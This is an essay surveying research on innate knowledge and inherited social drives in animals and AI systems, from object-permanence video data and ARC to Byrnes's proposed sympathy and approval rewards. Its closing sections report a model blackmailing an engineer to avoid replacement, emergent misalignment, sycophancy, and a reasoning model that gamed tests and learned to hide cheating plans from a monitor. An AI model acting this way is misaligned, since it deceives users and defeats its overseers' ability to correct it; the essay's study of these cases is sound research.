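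Models that generate video still have trouble with hidden objects. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe generated videos in which objects vanish behind a screen and reappear in impossible places, or pass through solid barriers. To put the prior of object permanence into the training data, they built 150 kinds of animated scene, many adapted from infant experiments, and generated 10,000 five-second clips of each, about 2,000 hours in all. In one kind, two marked boxes close over different objects, switch places and open again, and each object must still be in its original box.

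A model they trained on these clips came third of 14 when people compared the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them, and first among the four that simply continue a video. The ranking doesn't show how often the top models got the physics right. The experiment also provides little evidence about infants, because they don't learn from 2,000 hours of video in which objects reappear on cue. But it shows that developers who want a system to have a piece of core knowledge can design data that teach it instead of programming it in.

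### Learning from one child's view

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues at New York University tested how much a neural network could learn from a single child's experience. They trained it on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one boy, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and on transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to match pictures with the words that accompanied them. Given a word such as "ball", it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This supported the view that a child could learn the meanings of some words by association, without inherited assumptions specific to word learning, though the study did not test grammar or physics.

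Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a vision network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, and another version on 132 hours from one child. The network receives one frame of a video and a random tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network has to use the few visible patches of the second to infer how things have moved.

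To find objects, the researchers then moved one small patch of a picture, had the network predict what else would move, and counted whatever moved with the patch as part of the same object. The resulting outlines were about as good as those from some systems trained on outlines drawn by people. The network was also over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It scored close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or removes something, but the pass mark was low, since a prediction only had to be closer to the real later frame than the earlier frame was.

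The comparisons between networks are more informative about inheritance than the scores. A V-JEPA 2 network that learned from the same children's videos did much worse on the physics tests. A version of the new network that saw equal parts of both frames did much worse at tracking motion, judging depth and outlining objects. Small differences in what a learner tries to predict can therefore determine what it learns from a child's experience. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", the view that children inherit an architecture, a learning rule and some compact procedures for reading out what they have learned, but no knowledge of particular things.

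The researchers say their results challenge theories that give infants extensive innate content. They have no result for object permanence, the most disputed case, because a network that sees two frames has no memory for hidden objects. The single child's recordings also start late, at nine months, whereas experiments suggest that by about three and a half months infants expect hidden objects to persist. And because the child wears the camera on her head and points it at whatever interests her, any inherited attraction to faces or moving things has already influenced what the network sees.

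### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

Chicks allow a closer comparison because researchers can control everything the birds see. In 2013 the psychologist Justin Wood reported that chicks raised with a single virtual object could recognise it from viewpoints they had never seen. This seemed to require more than they could have learned from such limited experience.

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023) reports a later experiment in which Wood's group trained AI models on the kind of visual experience the chicks had. The researchers built virtual copies of the chicks' chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They used these images to train vision transformers, general-purpose networks that many engineers think need especially large amounts of data. The networks solved the same recognition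 tasks as the chicks.

This undermines an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, since one object seen from a few angles was evidently enough to learn from, but it doesn't show that the chicks learned the way the networks did. The networks also started with an assumption, because their training treated pictures taken close together in time as views of the same thing. That is usually true because objects persist, so the researchers had built in a weak version of the continuity that Spelke attributes to infants. Chicks may rely on something similar. Wood and Samantha Wood found that chicks have trouble recognising an object from new angles if they have only seen it change abruptly rather than smoothly.

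The comparison also leaves out the hardest task that young chicks have passed, working out which screen could hide an object. Chicks do this with hardly more experience than these networks had, and nobody has yet shown that a network trained on such limited experience can do it too.

### Can language models learn impossible languages?

An impossible language is one that universal grammar would rule out. In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that language models learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease, and that we therefore can't learn anything about human language from them.

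In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether language models learn ordinary English more easily than unnatural versions of it. They trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on about 100 million words of English, roughly what a child hears by her early teens, and on altered versions of the same text. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence. In another, the ending that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb, a rule that depends on counting and that no known language has. The models learned ordinary English best and randomly shuffled English worst. The counting rule was harder for them to learn than normal agreement, but they still learned it fairly well.

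This counts against the claim that the models learn every language equally well, but explaining it doesn't require anything like universal grammar. A network that predicts the next word does better when related words are close together, and most of the alterations moved related words apart.

Follow-up studies in 2025 had less clear results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained models on 12 languages and found that they mostly learned a real language better than altered versions of it, but didn't neatly separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 learned most impossible versions just as easily as the originals. So any preference these models have for human-like languages is weak and depends on how the language is altered.

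A weak preference may still matter, because iterated learning can amplify weak biases over generations. To test whether this preference could produce known universals, researchers would have to train models on one another's output. The existing studies trained each model on human-written text, so they measure the bias of a single learner.

The experiments weaken one version of Chomsky's argument. If a general-purpose network can learn much of English grammar from 100 million words, that much text must contain the evidence needed to learn it. But children speak grammatically years before they have heard that many words. An inherited bias could explain why they need fewer, and so could talking with people who respond.

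### Puzzles designed around core knowledge

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, tried in 2019 to compare people and machines fairly. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. In his view, the designers of a fair test should state what knowledge it assumes and measure how efficiently a system learns something new. For his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), he chose the priors that infants have in Spelke's theory: objects, goals, counting and basic geometry.

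Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. For example, every enclosed area might turn yellow, or the largest shape might move until it touches a wall. The puzzles use no words or cultural knowledge, and nearly every puzzle has a different rule.

Programs did badly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, mainly by searching through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand. Language models that reason at length before answering have since overtaken that approach. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original version. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

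ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out both the goal and the rules. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at the time of release scored about 0.5%. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

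These scores make it hard to argue that a machine needs hand-built core knowledge to solve problems that depend on such knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that a learner with only a child's experience can do without it, because the systems learned from a large part of what people have written, and developers can also train them on puzzles of the same type. OpenAI, for instance, said in 2024 that it had used most of the public practice puzzles to train the version of o3 that took the original test. The test controls what knowledge a puzzle requires, but not how the solver acquired it.

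### Squeezing a network through a genome

Other researchers deliberately give a network inherited knowledge. Real genomes are far too small to list a brain's connections, and Zador's group imposed a similar limit in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A large network, corresponding to the brain, does the task, while a small one, corresponding to the genome, only sets the large one's connections.

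In the first experiment, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits. It had about 636,000 adjustable numbers (connection strengths and a few others), while the small network had fewer than 2,000.

1. Every cell in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, a little like the chemical markers on real nerve cells. The label of an input cell gives its position in the picture.
2. The large network starts with random connections and learns the task for a short time.
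3. The small network receives the labels of two connected cells and learns to predict how strong the connection between them has become. It is too small to memorise all the strengths, so it has to find rules that cover many connections at once.
4. The small network then generates a complete new set of connections. These are cruder than the ones it learned from, and they become the starting point for the next generation of the large network.
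5. The cycle repeats about 500 times.

The method searches for a genome G that minimizes J = E<sub>0</sub>(G) + γH(G). E<sub>0</sub> is the large network's error before it has learned anything in its own lifetime, H is the genome's size, and γ sets the weight of size relative to error. In practice, the researchers fixed the genome's size and reduced the error.

| Task | How many times smaller the genome is | Correct before any learning | Correct after full training without a genome |
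|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections would get about 10% right on either task. Shuffling the inherited connections for digits lowered the score to that level, so the small network had passed on the arrangement of the connections and not just a suitable mix of strong and weak ones. In the video game BeamRider, a new network played almost as well as a trained one even when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

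The inheritance helped less reliably with a different task. A network that inherited the ability to recognise digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random initial connections, perhaps because it first had to unlearn the digits. But networks that inherited connections suited to the ten photographic categories learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training data, instead of about 20. Directly copying all the trained connections worked equally well, but required passing on 92 times as many numbers.

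The benefit came from the early layers of the network, which process simple visual features. Networks that inherited only the first layer reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied that layer directly. Networks that inherited only the last two layers, which are closest to the final categories, learned more slowly than networks that inherited nothing. In this experiment, at least, simple features were more useful to inherit than category-specific ones.

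The small genome also made unnatural movements less likely. A simulated cheetah that had to run as fast as possible often learned to tumble or slide along on its back. Cheetahs that started from a compressed network ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, these cheetahs adapted faster than those that started from a direct copy of a trained network.

Shuvaev and colleagues had expected the inheritance to speed up learning as well, but on the photographs it did not. The networks started at a higher level and then improved at the same rate as any other network that had reached that level. The method also has an advantage over evolution, because each generation's learning directly rewrites the genome, much as Lamarck thought acquired traits were inherited, whereas real genes don't record what an animal has learned. The researchers reply that Darwinian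 evolution could reach a similar result more slowly if it favoured animals that learn a useful skill quickly.

The study shows that a small set of wiring rules can specify a fairly complex ability, so the size of the genome doesn't rule out innate skills. It doesn't show which skills animals inherit, and one of its opening examples is doubtful. The paper mentions a monkey's fear of snakes among the abilities present soon after birth, but Cook and Mineka's laboratory monkeys didn't fear snakes until they saw another monkey terrified of one.

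*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant of this method in which the genome specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection and the network draws from that range at random, which is closer to how brains develop. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies a genomic bottleneck to networks with memory that consist of several modules. With the bottleneck, these networks solved equally difficult tasks more efficiently than without it, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the task and the size of the modules.

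### Passing on a readiness to learn

A network can also inherit a learning bias instead of a finished skill. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Tom Griffiths published a way to do this for language. They started from a Bayesian model whose prior favours languages with short descriptions. Such a model can learn a pattern from a few examples, but it is too slow to learn from large amounts of real speech. A neural network can handle real speech but usually needs many examples. McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to transfer the Bayesian model's prior to a neural network.

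1. They drew an artificial language at random from the Bayesian model's prior. It might consist of strings in which a certain pair of symbols repeats, or in which one pattern sits inside another.
2. The network saw a small sample of the language, learned from it, and then took a test on further strings.
3. The researchers adjusted the network's starting weights so that the same amount of learning would have produced a better test result.
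4. They repeated this for 25,000 languages.

The network keeps only starting weights that make languages of this type easy to learn, not what it learned about any one language. On 56 test languages, it learned from few examples about as well as the Bayesian model, while a network with ordinary starting weights needed far more examples. It also took at most a few minutes, whereas the Bayesian model could take days.

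McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on more than eight million words that adults had said to English-speaking children. It predicted new sentences only slightly better than an ordinary network. With that much speech to learn from, a general-purpose learner can make up for most of what the prior supplied. An inherited bias therefore matters most when data are scarce, and a child in the first years of language has less to learn from than a commercial language model does in training.

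This network resembles the laboratory monkeys more than the digit-recognising network does. It can't do anything useful before training, and the only sign of its inherited prior is how little experience it needs. The prior is spread across many connections in the starting weights, so nobody could find it by looking for a stored rule. But McCoy and Griffiths chose the prior themselves, so their success can't show that children have a similar one.

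### Whose priors are in the text?

Experiments with language models are also hard to interpret because the people who wrote the training text were shaped by whatever humans inherit as well as by their cultures. They describe objects that stay where someone left them, parents who love their children and rivals who feel jealous. A model can learn to reproduce all this without inheriting any of it. When a model appears to have human-like expectations, it may have learned them from people who were born with them.

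The text also comes from some people much more than others. In the 2023 paper "Which Humans?", Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared the answers one of OpenAI's GPT models gave to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70). The model also resembled Western participants in a test of how people group things. Westerners tend to pair two animals, for example, while people in many other societies tend to pair an animal with its food. The model's answers are therefore poor evidence of what all humans believe, for the same reason as psychology studies that tested mostly Americans.

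Yan Tao and colleagues found a similar bias in 2024. They compared five GPT models with survey data from 107 countries and territories, and the models' default answers came closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to the survey data for 71–81% of the countries and territories. Those models had evidently learned something about the values of other cultures.

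## Could evolved social drives be built into AI systems?

A language model can learn from human writing that pain is unpleasant, but this knowledge alone doesn't give it a drive to avoid causing pain. People can also have the knowledge without the drive. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to a small group of psychopathic offenders, who judged which acts were permissible much as other people did. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched films of hands touching each other, sometimes lovingly and sometimes painfully. Brain areas that respond when a person feels such touches were less active in the offenders, but the difference shrank markedly when the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. The offenders could apparently share another person's feelings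 but seldom did so unprompted.

An AI system might likewise predict exactly how much an action would hurt someone and ignore that harm when deciding what to do. Some researchers therefore want to build in a drive to care about others.

### Maternal instincts and guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, though he said he didn't know how. He expects any capable AI system to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doubts that people can keep systems much smarter than themselves submissive. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*).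 In an interview that Crest Africa quotes, he said intelligence is "just one part of a being". He was still making the case that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

Experiments on mice support the idea that caring for the young is a separate drive. Virgin male mice usually attack pups. When Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a particular group of cells in the hypothalamus of such males in 2014, the males groomed the pups instead, without having become any more intelligent.

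Parental drives also rely on cues. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, partly because the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood. An AI "mother" would need some way to recognise its "babies", and Hinton hasn't said how it would do so. A baby also controls only some of what its mother does. It can get fed by crying, but she decides where it lives. People with an AI mother might be safe and well looked after but still have little say in their own lives.

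Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, objected on similar grounds. She called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity or agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in it. Neither objection shows that a caring drive is impossible, and Shear's alternative would still have to give a much more powerful AI some reason to cooperate.

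Hinton argued that most AI systems with a maternal instinct wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal, since it will achieve less of it if it stops pursuing it. A system with a slightly wrong maternal instinct would therefore protect that too, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the system was powerful enough to resist correction.

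Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". In a 2022 paper he had described a system that predicts the results of several courses of action and takes the one with the lowest cost. Training can't alter the part of the system that calculates the basic costs. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, LeCun's two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. He described such objectives as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* includes another of his examples, not swinging an arm near people, especially when holding a kitchen knife.

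The simple rules are easier to build in, because engineers can train a detector for people and heavily penalise the system for moving a knife towards them, but such a rule can be only as reliable as the detector. Empathy is much harder to write as an objective, because the system has to recognise distress in forms its designers didn't anticipate. LeCun's two main guardrails can also conflict, for example when one person orders the system to hurt another.

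### Byrnes's four social rewards

Byrnes, whose theory of the brain explains how inherited drives could connect to learned concepts, has spent several years on the question Hinton left open. In his 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone has built an AI that learns and plans as the human brain does, and that programmers can give it any reward function. Byrnes expects the obvious choices to produce a "ruthless sociopath AI" that would lie and cheat whenever this brought more reward. He wants to work out which parts of the human reward function make people kind, and to write something similar in code.

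He divides the output of his proposed circuit for compassion and spite into four rewards. The table shows them for Maya, the woman whose friend smiled at her.

| | The other person is not thinking about Maya | The other person is thinking about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: the friend's happiness feels good to Maya and the friend's distress feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when the friend is pleased with her and bad when the friend is displeased |
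| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's distress feels good | Provocation Reward: it feels good to annoy the enemy, so Maya picks fights |

Byrnes would give an AI the two friendly rewards and leave out the hostile ones.

Sympathy Reward could produce kindness because Maya feels bad when her friend is in pain and learns that helping her friend makes the feeling stop. In *Social drives 1*, a 2025 post, Byrnes explains why the reward must also respond to suffering that she believes is happening but can't see. If she felt bad only while she could see her friend, she could stop the feeling by closing her eyes instead of helping. In his account, the kind of learned predictor that makes the mere thought of a spider alarming also makes Maya feel bad at the thought of a friend's pain, so she wants to help even a friend who is far away. He thinks people find moral principles such as "prevent suffering"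 appealing largely for the same reason.

Approval Reward is less obvious, and Byrnes considers it more important for safety. It extends from friends who are present to friends a person only imagines. If Maya considers telling a lie that nobody could discover, she may picture how a friend would react and immediately feel ashamed. If she tells the truth, she may feel proud even though nobody is watching.

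In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes contrasts this with a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, which is compatible with breaking them when unobserved. The button reward depends only on what the robot does, whereas Approval Reward also depends on what a person is thinking. Byrnes calls reward functions like the button "behaviorist" and says that nearly all reward functions in AI research are of this type.

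Approval Reward might also explain why most people don't pursue distant goals ruthlessly. Byrnes thinks that someone saving for a car she will buy in three months enjoys saving from the start, despite the apparent sacrifice, because she is proud of it and tells her friends about it. If so, what others would admire influences most long-term plans. That sounds right for many plans, but he supports it with everyday examples rather than experiments, and people also save because they are afraid of being poor.

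### How sympathy and approval fail in people

People can escape the discomfort of someone else's pain without helping. As Byrnes points out, Maya could look away, decide that her friend is fine, or persuade herself that the friend doesn't matter. She could also come to see the friend as an enemy, or as less than a person. Sympathy Reward makes each of these responses tempting, so the drive behind compassion can also encourage dehumanisation.

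There is good evidence that people avoid empathy. In 2019 Daryl Cameron and colleagues repeatedly offered people a choice between describing a person in a photograph and trying to feel what that person felt. Across 11 studies with about 1,200 participants, people chose empathy only about 35% of the time. They also tended to avoid it when the people in the photographs were smiling, which suggests that people avoid empathy because it takes effort as well as because it can be painful.

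A 2006 study by Tania Singer and colleagues supports the idea that hostility can reverse sympathy. Participants played a money game with two actors, one of whom played fairly and one unfairly, and then watched both receive painful shocks. In men, brain areas linked to empathy responded less to the unfair player's pain, and areas linked to reward responded more. Women's responses to the two players differed much less.

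Sympathy can also go to the wrong target. Byrnes mentions people's concern for teddy bears and the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Even when the target is right, Maya may give her friend what she would want rather than what her friend wants. And if other people's distress moves her, they can manipulate her by pretending to be upset.

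A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might try to make everyone feel as much pleasure as possible, regardless of what they wanted from life. Byrnes imagines it strapping people to tables and giving them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward usually prevents such behavior in humans, because friends would disapprove of someone who secretly put antidepressants in their drinks.

But Approval Reward promotes whatever a person's friends admire, and some groups admire cruelty. It also produces status-seeking. An AI that wanted admiration and could alter people's brains might turn everyone into adoring fans. One of Byrnes's readers reported that he began to feel proud of selfish acts after he replaced the person he imagined approving of him with a fictional character. One man's report is weak evidence, but an AI could probably change whose approval it imagines much more easily than a person could.

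Approval Reward may not exist as a separate drive. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival theory in which people have mental machinery specifically for learning, obeying and enforcing social rules. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes doubts that people inherit such machinery and attributes much of it to culture. If she is right, copying human drives would leave out much of what makes people follow rules, and an AI would also need something like a human culture to learn from.

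### Marblestone's case for many training signals

Byrnes's programme assumes that much of what makes a brain human comes from its reward function. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues for this in the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory. He divides a learning system into architecture, learning rule and training signals, and says that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third. Since 2016 he has proposed that evolution gave brains many specific signals that train different areas to do different things. On this view, a squirrel and a person have fairly similar learning machinery, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person learns to talk because their inherited signals reward different things.

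Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes locates the innate drives. This is suggestive, but those regions also regulate breathing, temperature and much else, so some of their cell types may have nothing to do with teaching. Fruit flies provide more direct evidence. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, each signaling to particular compartments of the area where flies learn associations.

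Songbirds are the best example, because researchers can compare the dopamine signal with what the bird is learning. When a young bird practises alone, its dopamine cells respond to how closely each note matches its memory of the tutor's song. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The bird therefore inherits a way of rewarding itself that depends on what it has learned and on who is listening, and Approval Reward would need both features.

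A computer experiment shows why evolution might add rewards for things that aren't useful in themselves. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched for the reward function that would lead a simple simulated animal to eat the most over its lifetime. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of the animal's life, inside closed boxes. The best reward functions rewarded the animal for opening boxes as well as for eating, so it had already learned to open them by the time they contained food.

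Marblestone concedes that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's account may have little to offer AI safety.

### Experiments on agents with social drives

Researchers have already given simple social drives to artificial agents, though not the ones Byrnes describes. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind tested a dislike of inequality, which economists had used to explain why people cooperate. Five agents collected apples in a video game, and each received this reward:

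r<sub>i</sub> − α/(N − 1) × Σ<sub>j</sub> max(e<sub>j</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ<sub>j</sub> max(e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub>, 0)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is what the agent has just earned, e is a running average of an agent's recent earnings, and N is the number of agents. The first penalty acts like envy and the second like guilt. If one agent has been earning 10 and the other four have been earning 4 each, the guilt penalty is 6β for the rich agent and the envy penalty is 1.5α for each poor agent.

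The researchers used two games in which selfish agents do badly as a group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. Guilt made the agents clean it more. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees, and agents can fine one another. Envy worked much better than guilt in Harvest. One envious agent among the five was enough to help the whole group, because it fined the agents that took too much.

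Jane Wang, Hughes and colleagues then let such drives evolve. Each agent had one network that learned to play and another that turned the group's recent earnings into an extra reward. Cooperation evolved when all five agents in a game shared a reward network and selection favoured the networks whose groups earned the most, but not when agents met at random and selection favoured the individuals that earned the most. A social drive can therefore evolve in artificial agents, but only under the right kind of selection, which competition between AI companies may not provide.

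A 2019 experiment by Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman came closer to sympathy. Their agent estimated how good a situation was for another agent by imagining that the two had swapped places, and added this estimate to its own score. It did less harm to others in two small grid worlds. But it judged the other agent's position by its own preferences, so it would make the same mistake Maya makes when she gives her friend what she herself would like.

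These agents never had to work out who counted as a friend or what another agent was feeling, because the programmers supplied the other agents' scores or positions directly. The experiments show that adding a social reward can change behaviour in the intended direction, but they don't test whether the reward would keep working in an agent clever enough to interfere with it.

### Would the drives work without human conditions?

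Byrnes is hopeful mainly because some people turn out wise and kind, which he calls an "existence proof" in *My AGI safety research*. Those people also had parents, grew up slowly and lived among others who could stop them from doing harm. He worries most that social drives have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a society where nobody has overwhelming power.

Children who grow up without normal care show how much upbringing matters. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions to enter foster care or stay where they were. At age three and a half, about half of the fostered children were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. Both groups had presumably inherited the same drives. Developers can decide what an AI experiences in training,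 but they don't know which parts of a human childhood it would need.

Byrnes explores the effect of power in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught. A superintelligence might be so sure of escaping detection that it would never picture this. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, without expecting either to catch them. If human kindness does need occasional real contact with people who can object, programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it. Byrnes doesn't settle the argument. The optimist is right that pride can keep people behaving well when no one is watching, but no human has ever had as much power over others as the system Byrnes imagines, so human experience can't show how long pride would have that effect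 in such a system.

Inherited drives also rely on cues that can mislead, as they did for the Taiwanese couples who grew up together. Byrnes thinks people recognise one another partly through innate detectors for faces, ways of walking and speech sounds. An AI with similar detectors might care about a video of a person as much as about a real one, and neglect someone it knew only as a line in a database. Programmers could give it better detectors, but they would still have to decide what it should care about.

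Some people seem to lack these drives. Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people are motivated to follow and enforce norms as ends in themselves, and he attributes the main form of sociopathy to unusually low physiological arousal. If he is right, a drive can be built in and still be too weak to matter. AI developers would have to set its strength, and a mistake could affect every copy of the system.

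Some social drives are hostile. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they belonged to one of two groups, supposedly based on which of two painters they preferred. When the boys divided money between others, they favoured their own group, and they often gave it less than they could have if that put it further ahead of the other group. Byrnes answers that programmers needn't copy every drive. But the hostile drives may have useful effects that are easy to miss.

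A reader asked Byrnes why Approval Reward would make anyone punish people who break norms. Punishment wins approval only where people already take it as a sign of good values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied, in the comments on *Social drives 2*, that it starts with hostility. Suppose Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Alice begins to see Beth as an enemy, so she wants to punish her. People learn that anger shows what a person cares about, and they can then win approval by getting angry at the right things. An AI without the hostile rewards might still learn this pattern from people. But the envious agent in Harvest suggests that a group may depend on an unpleasant drive to enforce its norms.

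Byrnes tentatively favours building what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" rather than simply copying human sympathy and approval, as he once wanted to. Some people take pride in whatever the older children at school admire, while others love a subject first and later become proud of knowing it. Byrnes thinks the second route often makes people care about finding the truth and sharing it, even when it is unpopular. He would like to build such an AI and let it help work out what to do next. It would be less likely to flatter people, though a love of truth doesn't by itself include concern for them.

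*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* gives a reason for some optimism about aligning AI. Status is an abstract idea that takes different forms in different societies, yet many people pursue it all their lives, so evolution must have somehow directed them towards it. The essay adds that this doesn't show that aligning AI is easy. We also don't know whether evolution gave people a drive for status itself or for something simpler, such as the pleasure of other people's approval.

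### Language models

Today's language models first learn to predict human text, and developers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. Their social behaviour didn't come from a reward function like the one Byrnes has in mind. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says that a language model gives a particular answer almost entirely because people would write something similar in that situation. This would explain why models can act as if they cared about approval.

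In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun says language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". Human text also describes revenge and the desire to survive. In a test with fictional emails that Anthropic reported in 2025, one of its models tried to avoid being replaced by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The model may have been imitating stories about such situations or pursuing a goal, and the test couldn't fully separate the two.

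Kind behaviour that models learn from text can also be fragile. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. Later training can evidently change much more of a model's character than its developers intended.

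Rewarding models for people's approval has made them flatter users, which is one of the effects Byrnes's pessimist would predict. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, and that human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Part of the cause was that the company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. This training isn't Approval Reward in Byrnes's sense, because it rewards the model's output, not its thoughts.

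In the same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward a model for what it was thinking. They were training a reasoning model to write programs, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan to cheat in its notes before answering, so the researchers had a second model read the notes and penalised such plans. At first the model cheated less. With more training, it learned to leave the plan out of its notes and went on cheating. Byrnes's proposal would read a system's internal activity instead of its written notes, which might be harder to disguise. But the system might still find a way to avoid the penalty without helping anyone, as a person can by looking away from a suffering friend.
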